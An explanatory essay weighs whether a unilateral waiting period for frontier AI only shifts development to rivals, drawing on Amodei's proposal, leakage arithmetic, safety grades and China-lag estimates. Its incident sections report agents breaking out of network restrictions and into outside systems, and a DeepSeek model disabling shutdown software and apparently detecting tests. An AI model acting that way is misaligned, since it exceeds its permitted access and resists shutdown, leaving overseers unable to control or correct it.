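# Would a waiting period for frontier AI in one country or company only move development elsewhere?

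## What is a waiting period for frontier AI, and what is the objection to imposing one alone?

A waiting period for frontier AI is a minimum interval, set by law or by a company's own rule, between one leading AI model and the next. Depending on the rule, the developer must wait to train the next model, to use a new model in AI research, or to release it. Supporters want time to test a model, work on security, and study the model before it helps build another. The main objection is that one country or company cannot gain that time by acting alone, because others would keep developing AI.

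A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers build one with compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity that runs them. Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a general body of data. Later stages shape its conduct and prepare it for particular tasks. A model is released when people outside the company get access to it. The company's own staff can start using it earlier, mainly for AI research, and sometimes it is never released.

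Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, at the extreme without human involvement. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes that extreme as a closed loop, in which each version of a model produces a faster and more capable successor, and the gains grow each time. Nobody has closed the loop yet, but partial versions are already running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that AI was helping Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, improve its models nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

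### What a waiting period can delay

A wait before training prevents the developer from starting on the successor until the wait ends. The best-known proposal is the March 2023 open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. In late 2026, Anthropic voluntarily adopted a short wait when it decided to move the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

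Under a wait before research use, a developer can finish a new model, and possibly sell it, but can't use it to help make later models more capable until the wait ends. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law require this kind of wait.

A wait before release keeps a finished model from the public. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to Anthropic. No law required that delay. The executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026 only created a voluntary framework for companies to show certain advanced models to the federal government before wider release.

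These delays differ in how much they slow a company and how they affect its rivals. A company that has to wait before releasing a model can still use it right away to help build the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore does not count release delays as "pacing" (the current word for deliberately slowing AI development), since capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. It does count limits on compute or on AI-run research. Rivals learn a good deal from public models, so a release delay withholds something from them, while a training delay gives them time to narrow the gap.

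### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the waiting period. Amodei wants to slow AI development enough to get through the present stage safely, but he calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

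Under the proposed waiting period, a frontier developer with a model much more capable than earlier ones could not use it to improve the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period. Safety work would be exempt, so the new model could help to test systems or find security holes from the start. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the legislation would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones. It also reports that Amodei accepts AI as an aid to developers but distinguishes this from AI that builds its successor without human involvement. He says models cannot do the latter yet but may be able to soon.

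He calls this a speed limit because, if every model in a line had to wait 90 days before it could help build the next, the line could pass through only about four generations a year, however fast the models worked. With a 60-day wait, the limit would be about six. The limit holds only if each new model triggers the rule, and the proposal leaves much unspecified about when that happens. A law would need a test for "much more capable", or a developer could advance in steps too small to trigger the wait. The rule also allows older models to help in the meantime if their own wait has expired.

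The fifth principle, on pacing, would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that passes a given capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. The block would last until the developer met the standard, with no fixed time limit. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

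Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, models that Anthropic has judged safe for internal use can still do security and safety research during the wait, which is meant to give human researchers time to examine what they have built. Fourteen days is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. By the same arithmetic as before, it would allow about 26 generations a year, so it does little more than stop each model from being put to work on the next one immediately. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

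Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities research and which is exempt as safety research, and that nobody outside can see how it divides them. That is a fair complaint about any voluntary rule. Embedded evaluators could partly address it, and Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to outside assessment by METR. But the two kinds of research use much the same tools, and an evaluator would often have to judge a project by its purpose.

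### The objection: leakage and the race

A waiting period is unilateral when one country or company adopts it without a matching commitment from its rivals. Critics usually raise two objections to unilateral waiting together, although the objections rest on different claims.

One objection to imposing a waiting period alone is leakage, the rise in frontier development elsewhere that restraint in one place causes. Leakage can happen through relocation, when the restrained developer moves its work to a place without the rule, or through substitution, when other developers take up the customers, staff, chips or capital it gives up. The leakage rate is the extra development elsewhere divided by the development forgone where the rule applies. At a rate of one, the waiting period changes where the work is done or who does it, but total development stays the same.

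*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, an 80,000 Hours podcast essay that favours slowing down, argues that each week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and the best researchers, so no company wants to go first even if all agree that a slowdown would be safer. OpenAI included a version of this worry in its 2025 safety framework, which said the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

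The other objection is that a rival can catch up in the race even without leakage. Suppose a rival needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader makes no progress for the first three, the rival then needs only five more to catch up, even if it has hired no extra engineers and bought no extra chips.

American officials have mostly made the race argument. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, told Fox Business on 8 June 2026: "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency like the one that regulates American medicines. His reasoning applies directly to a 60-to-90-day wait, though nobody had yet proposed one.

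Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". According to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to have in mind Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so the remark is more about the stakes of the race than about a waiting period. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told a House committee a week later that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", which is the premise that makes losing the lead look dangerous and not just disadvantageous.

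Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, came closest to addressing a waiting period. He said on 13 September that "China will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

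None of the officials predicts in these remarks that American laboratories would move abroad. Johnson and Sacks also object less to slowing down than the quotations suggest. In the same exchange with reporters, Johnson said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." According to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks answered Amodei's first call for pacing, in September, with "go ahead", arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier themselves.

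This conflicts with the claim that every month counts, since a voluntary slowdown would delay the leading companies as much as a legally required one of the same length. The two men object to making a slowdown compulsory. Sacks suspects the laboratories of regulatory capture, meaning that they seek rules that protect their own position. A company can also end a voluntary slowdown the day a rival catches up, which would be harder if a statute required it.

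Amodei also takes the race seriously. He told CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was the chance that China and other adversaries would not slow down. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports the remark in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, alongside Chinese experts who see an effort to contain China behind the whole debate. In November, Amodei proposed pairing domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He also argued, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Whether a wait of 60 to 90 days fits within that lead depends on the size of the lead and how much the wait would shrink it. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would shrink it less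 than many people think.

### From the 2023 letter to autumn 2026

Both forms of the objection were made in 2023, three years before Amodei's proposal. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. The leading laboratories did not pause. In April Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a six-month pause would simply benefit China. In September, in a debate held by the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that any realistic pause would leave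 China out and would push research towards countries that had not joined.

By 2026, some of the calls to slow down came from the companies themselves. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the industry had a gas pedal but no "brake pedal" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*). In his September essay, Amodei said he had changed his mind because models had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The request had also narrowed, from a halt to all training above a given level to a limit on one use of a new model.

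Many of those who want a slowdown have asked for a joint one. The 2023 letter called for a pause that would "include all key actors". Clark pointed to the Cold War, when hostile powers found ways to stabilise parts of the nuclear arms race, and Anthropic's first slowdown pledge applied only if every rival did the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the last step of Amodei's September plan was coordination with China, on the condition that Beijing not overtake the United States and its allies. The objection that others would carry on mostly doesn't apply to proposals like these. The dispute over them is whether rivals would sign and keep their word, and Sacks thinks China "very unlikely" to join. The objection applies more to a federal wait of 60 to 90 days, which would bind American developers whether or not China agreed to anything,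 and to the 14-day rule, which binds Anthropic alone.

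## What has to be true for waiting alone to make matters worse?

A developer that waits alone gives up some progress. For the wait to leave the whole world in more danger, four premises have to hold together:

1. The waiting period slows the developer it binds.
2. Other developers do more work because of the wait, or they close the gap while it lasts.
3. Those other developers are less cautious than the one that waits.
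4. The danger they add exceeds the danger that the wait removes.

Most statements of the objection leave out some of these conditions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about who has the power to stop a frontier model, write that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". That would be true if rivals did all the work the company gave up and did it no more carefully, which is a much stronger claim than that they would keep developing AI.

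### What would refute each premise

A wait might not slow a company that advanced in small enough steps or labeled most of its research as safety work. An auditor could check by comparing how fast the company's models improved before and after the rule took effect. But an unchanged pace would do little to help the case for waiting, because a wait that doesn't slow development also removes little danger. The exception is a wait whose benefit comes mainly from what people do in the meantime, such as testing the new model.

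Rosenbacke and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for a first step that would not slow development. A laboratory would publish who can stop a model and keep a record of each major decision, naming the person responsible. One company could do this next week without helping any rival, though it would not gain any time.

The premise about other developers has two parts, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the wait moves development to rivals, which would show up as hiring, chip orders or training runs beyond what they had already planned. If their plans are the same with and without the wait, this part is false. The second is that rivals close the gap, which they could do just by following their existing plans. They might instead slow down when the leader does, either because they depend on the leader's work or because they agree to wait too. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate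 On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, complains that opponents keep attacking a unilateral pause when almost nobody wants one. It quotes Pause AI, the largest activist group in the area, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign.

An opponent of waiting has to show that the developers who gain take less care than those who wait. Which developers those are depends on who waits. If the United States waits, they are mainly Chinese. If Anthropic waits alone, OpenAI and Google are better placed to gain than anyone in China.

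The last premise compares two amounts, so it can be false even if the other three are true. For example, the wait could still be worthwhile if only a little work moved to careless developers.

### Relocation, substitution and catch-up

In March 2025, Anthropic warned the American government that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", though it was worried about electricity, not safety rules (quoted in Gilad Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). A developer that moves can take its staff and methods with it, so it need not become less careful, but it does escape inspections and reporting duties at home.

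Substitution would probably start with customers, who can switch faster than staff or capital can move. According to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. But a firm that chose a Chinese model for its price would have chosen it without any wait, so its choice adds nothing to the leakage rate. Under Amodei's proposal, the new model could stay on sale during the wait, so customers would have no reason to leave until its successor was late.

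*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) collects examples of restrictions that pushed activity out of sight. American prosecutors dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. These cases make leakage plausible, but they involve people buying chips and using finished models, so they don't show how much frontier development would move if a developer had to wait.

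A follower can gain on the leader without any leakage. If a wait delays the leader's next model by two months and the follower finishes its own on schedule, the lead shrinks by two months even though the leakage rate is zero.

So we cannot determine from leakage alone whether a wait would give up too much of the lead. The remedies differ as well. A law that bound American companies wherever they trained would address relocation but not catch-up. Tighter export controls on chips could slow a Chinese follower, but they wouldn't stop OpenAI from taking Anthropic's customers.

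### The test as a formula

The premises fit into one line of arithmetic:

Net gain = B(1 − L × r) − K

B is the risk that the wait removes where the rule applies. L is the leakage rate. r is the risk per unit of development elsewhere, relative to the same unit at home, so r = 2 means work elsewhere is twice as dangerous. K is the harm from a smaller lead. B and K must be in the same unit, such as the probability of a catastrophe. Waiting alone makes matters worse when the result is below zero.

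This example assumes for now that K is zero and that a wait prevents ten units of development at home. With L = 0.3, three units appear elsewhere. With r = 2, those three carry as much risk as six at home. The wait removes ten units' worth of risk and adds six, so 40% of the gain remains.

If L rises to 0.6 and r stays at 2, six units appear elsewhere and carry as much risk as twelve at home. The wait then increases total risk by a fifth of what the rule removed. The break-even leakage rate is 1 divided by r, or 0.5 when r is 2. If work elsewhere is only as dangerous as work at home, leakage has to be complete to cancel the whole gain.

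These numbers are illustrative. L has no established value for frontier AI. The closest thing economists have measured is carbon leakage, the increase in emissions abroad when one country restricts its own.

K, the loss from a smaller lead, affects the result even when leakage is small. If L = 0.3 and r = 2, the wait is worthwhile only if K is less than 40% of B. With no leakage, the wait does net harm only if K exceeds B. David Sacks's remark that "every month counts" is a claim about K. The argument that China will simply do the work instead is about L and would need different evidence.

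K is also the hardest term to agree on, because it depends on what a person fears. Scott Bessent's remark about "good guys" and "bad guys" concerns what a hostile government would do with powerful AI, even if its engineers were very careful. People who share that fear will put K high, while those who think nobody yet knows how to control such a system will put it lower, since being first is worth less if the winner cannot control what it has built.

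The formula makes two simplifications. It treats all of B as if it could leak, but part of the benefit may come from what researchers learn during the wait, which a rival's extra work doesn't undo. It also treats r as fixed, but a rival that suddenly has a chance to overtake might cut corners, a possibility studied in formal models of racing companies. The wait itself would then raise r.

### Are the other developers less cautious?

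The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers from different countries on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute has a position in this debate because it published the 2023 pause letter, but seven outside experts did the grading. The table gives the overall results and those for three of the six areas. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Developer | Parent company's country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
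|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
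| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American developers average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. That supports the premise for a wait by the United States as a whole, though a score half as high doesn't mean twice the risk, and nobody can calculate r from these grades. The American scores span a wider range than the gap between the two averages. If Anthropic waited alone, most of the work could pass to OpenAI, which has the next-best score, or to xAI, which scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

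The grades rest mostly on public documents, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered its survey, and none has published a full safety framework. The index attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. Z.ai and Alibaba both did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, an area that includes tests of how models behave.

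The panel also criticised the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Because of the objection to waiting alone, the more cautious companies are already less cautious than they promised to be.

Governments have tested individual Chinese models. In July 2026, the main American tester, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (CAISI 2026). The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or to prompt into breaking its rules than other Chinese open-weight models. In 2025, NIST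 had found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to hijacking than leading American ones, so at least one Chinese developer may be improving on this point.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. It was also much less capable than the best American models. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American systems. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so these results compare the models' abilities rather than their safeguards.

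Chinese testers have found problems too. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that describes itself as independent, ran 34 evaluations on a DeepSeek model released in October. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, when warned that shutdown was near, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the model was instructed to allow shutdown. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek models in several tests, but Fangcun cautioned that it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

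### What Chinese law requires before release

Chinese developers also work under rules that have no federal equivalent in the United States. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require a company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The service must also follow "core socialist values". Abiri notes that the government softened the first draft of the measures by dropping a general licensing requirement and a clause that demanded accurate output.

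The Chinese rules give the state a checkpoint before release, whereas the American order of June 2026 created only a voluntary one. But much of what the Chinese rules control is political content, and they cover only products for the public, so a company can use a new model in its own research without passing the checkpoint. Amodei's waiting period would restrict research use but not release.

China has since added rules that more closely address the dangers that worry Amodei. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes a May 2026 policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says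 would be the first in the world. But China has not proposed embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has accepted.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. China's written rules give his claim some support, but it is harder to tell from outside whether officials would enforce them against a leading company in the middle of a race.

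### Open weights

Chinese developers' habit of releasing open weights is the stronger evidence for the premise about caution. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this. CAISI points out that anyone who hosts such a model can get round its safeguards, and Gomes cites the British institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove the safeguards within minutes. He adds that closed models have a similar weakness when their owners let customers retrain them.

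The House Homeland Security Committee calls open release a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, backed by state policy and capital. If that is right, Chinese developers would not give up the practice merely because a model was dangerous. But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that some had begun to restrict it by November 2026. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs, a month after the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

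Removing those abilities is difficult. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot took dangerous cyber material out of one model's training data, and the model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important test.

The companies were partly anticipating the government. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters had to start registering covered transfers at once, before the list was final. The draft would restrict core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover open-source technology already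 in the public domain, and that other open-source exports could get automatic licences. The rule may therefore still allow much open-source release.

### The incidents at American companies

The best-documented failures of control in 2026 happened in the United States. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers had noticed some of the traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

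The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before either company had disclosed these events, so the high grades for OpenAI and Anthropic don't reflect them. All of the break-ins began in testing or training, so a rule about public release would not have prevented them.

Nobody outside China knows whether its developers have had similar accidents. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews their technical papers and finds agents that misused network access they already had and sometimes crashed internal systems, but no break-in at another organisation. According to Ding and Anderson, Kimi K3 broke out of a British test environment but did not attack other companies' websites. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. American companies had no general federal duty to publish theirs either, but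 OpenAI and Anthropic did. That openness is a form of caution, but it also makes the American companies look worse in a simple count of known incidents.

For misuse by criminals, r is probably above one when work moves from the leading American companies to Chinese ones, because open weights take away the developer's control. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because the most capable models are American, and so are the agents known to have broken into outside organisations. An extra month of work by a developer behind the frontier also tends to produce a less capable model than a month of work at the frontier, which lowers r even if the developer that is behind is careless. The incidents also affect B, because a wait removes more risk when development at home is more dangerous.

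### Abiri's attack on the race argument

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes the fullest case against the idea that a country must hold back safety rules to win a race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes people in its favour, including Amodei, who told the Senate in July 2023 that a pause would only hand America's power to adversaries with different values. Abiri does not dispute that countries are competing, but he argues that deregulation would make the winner safer only if three assumptions were true.

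One condition is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri thinks it does not, because the advantage disappears within months. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers changing jobs, and he doubts that export controls can stop it.

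Another assumption is that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri argues that good rules often help by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment, and he says environmental standards pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles. This is his least useful argument for a waiting period, because a 90-day wait is supposed to cause delay, whereas clear rules on liability or disclosure might well speed up an industry.

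The remaining assumption is that the leader gains more security by arriving first than it loses through hasty deployment. Abiri considers cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AI that its makers cannot control. He argues that if a rival has the same dangerous capability a few months later, the leader has accepted a permanent risk for a temporary benefit. Officials in Beijing also speak of AI as a contest between major powers and have avoided rules that would slow their companies, so each government can cite the other's leniency to justify its own.

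Some of his evidence is dated because it ends in early 2025. Part of it also comes from tests on which the best models already scored close to full marks, so the gap in scores would have narrowed even if one side had kept a real advantage. His argument is also about deregulation, and a country that can't gain a lasting lead by racing could still lose something by waiting. If followers are only a few months behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days uses up a large share of the lead.

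Abiri's opponents have a better reply than this, based on his own concession that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as the ability to secure critical infrastructure. A temporary lead can be enough for that. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work, and a few months' head start helps defenders repair weaknesses before attackers can find them.

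Recursive self-improvement would make the reply even stronger. If each model helped build the next one faster, a developer three months ahead might produce several generations before its rival produced one, and the gap would grow instead of shrinking. Abiri's record of shrinking gaps comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research, so it can't rule this out. But this is also when people would have the least time to check each model before it started work on its successor. A faster loop would therefore raise both K and B.

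## How far behind is China, and how much does it gain from American work?

If the United States waits alone, what it gives up depends partly on the size of its lead. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. This lag is the time since American models first had the capabilities that Chinese models have now. China could take more or less time than that to reach today's American level. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, treats the catch-up time as a separate and less certain forecast, because it depends on chips, staff and how much new AI speeds up research.

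The effect of an American wait also depends on where China's progress comes from. Chinese developers would still make progress through their own work, but they would stop gaining from copying new American models once there were none left to copy.

### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

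Some of that range comes from the timing of releases. The lag jumps when an American company releases a better model and drops when a Chinese company releases a competing one, so an estimate made just after a Chinese release makes China look closer than it usually is.

Several estimates from mid-2026 were lower than Epoch's average. The British AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete,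 according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

The Epoch and Mozilla figures of about four months don't contradict the seven-month average. They compare open models with closed ones, regardless of where they were made, and cover a more recent period.

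In May, the American testers at CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. That is above the British range, which covers the same model, so the choice of tests can shift the result by a month or more.

Single rankings are even less reliable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July, yet it fell far short of the best American systems in the joint British and American cyber test. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Anthropic led by 2.7% in March. But even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

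By November, China's lag seemed to be growing again. According to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware, Epoch put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, while Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware says the lag could grow to nine months.

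### What release dates leave out

Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

Release dates can understate China's lag. Anthropic had Mythos in February but didn't release it until June. If a Chinese company released an equal model in December, it would be six months behind by release date but ten months behind by the date Anthropic had the capability. ChinaTalk adds two months to the usual estimate to allow for such delays, which brings the lag to about nine months. The two months are the writer's judgement, since companies seldom say when they finished a model.

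Whether to measure the gap by release date or internal date depends on the danger. The release date is a fair measure for misuse, because that is when criminals and ordinary customers get access to a model. For recursive self-improvement, the internal date matters more, because the developer can start using the model for research then.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how far behind Chinese companies would be without distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. As ChinaTalk describes it, the estimate has three steps:

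1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

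The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch observes. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so the estimate implies about 3.25 months per doubling. The 6.5 months recovered through distillation therefore equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Two other analyses compare compute across each whole country. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses an American-to-Chinese ratio of five and expects a lag of three to six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a ratio of ten and equates it with a lag of one to two years. The table applies both conversions to all three ratios, assuming that each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time to the lag.

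| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | Lag at IFP's conversion | Lag at Astral Codex Ten's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 months | 8 to 17 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 12 to 24 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 14 to 29 months |

The estimate of how much China gains from copying depends on the starting numbers. With a ratio of five, IFP's conversion gives roughly the lag that Epoch observes, which leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. With a ratio of 16 and Astral Codex Ten's conversion, copying could be shortening the lag by well over a year. IFP's ratio is probably the most relevant because it compares the leading developers, whereas a country's total includes chips that do other work.

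The second step also assumes that both sides get the same capability from the same compute. If Chinese engineers use their chips better, the lag without distillation would be shorter than 13 months.

The third step has the least support. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that on AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. So a developer can copy much of a model's skill cheaply, though less of it carries over to a very small model.

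These experiments differ from copying Claude because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could record all of its reasoning, which Anthropic now hides. The student models were also small, and the tests had answers that a computer could check. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on one science test and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. For broad capabilities, Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the reduction is several-fold. That guess is consistent with IFP's factor of four but is too imprecise to distinguish it from three or seven.

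Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

ChinaTalk thinks IFP's estimate of 6.5 months for China's gain from copying is too low, because Chinese companies also learn from American ones in other ways. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's other correction, which puts the true lag at nine months. Together, the two corrections imply that China would be more than 15 months behind without copying, whereas IFP's compute ratio implies only 13. Both can be right only if American companies have some advantage besides compute, such as better staff or data. ChinaTalk's own headline estimate of 13 to 14 months without American help includes neither correction in full.

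### How American work reaches China

Diffusion is the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's work, by whatever route. Distillation gets the most attention because American companies can count the messages that suspicious accounts send. Nobody has directly measured how many months of progress a follower gains from those messages.

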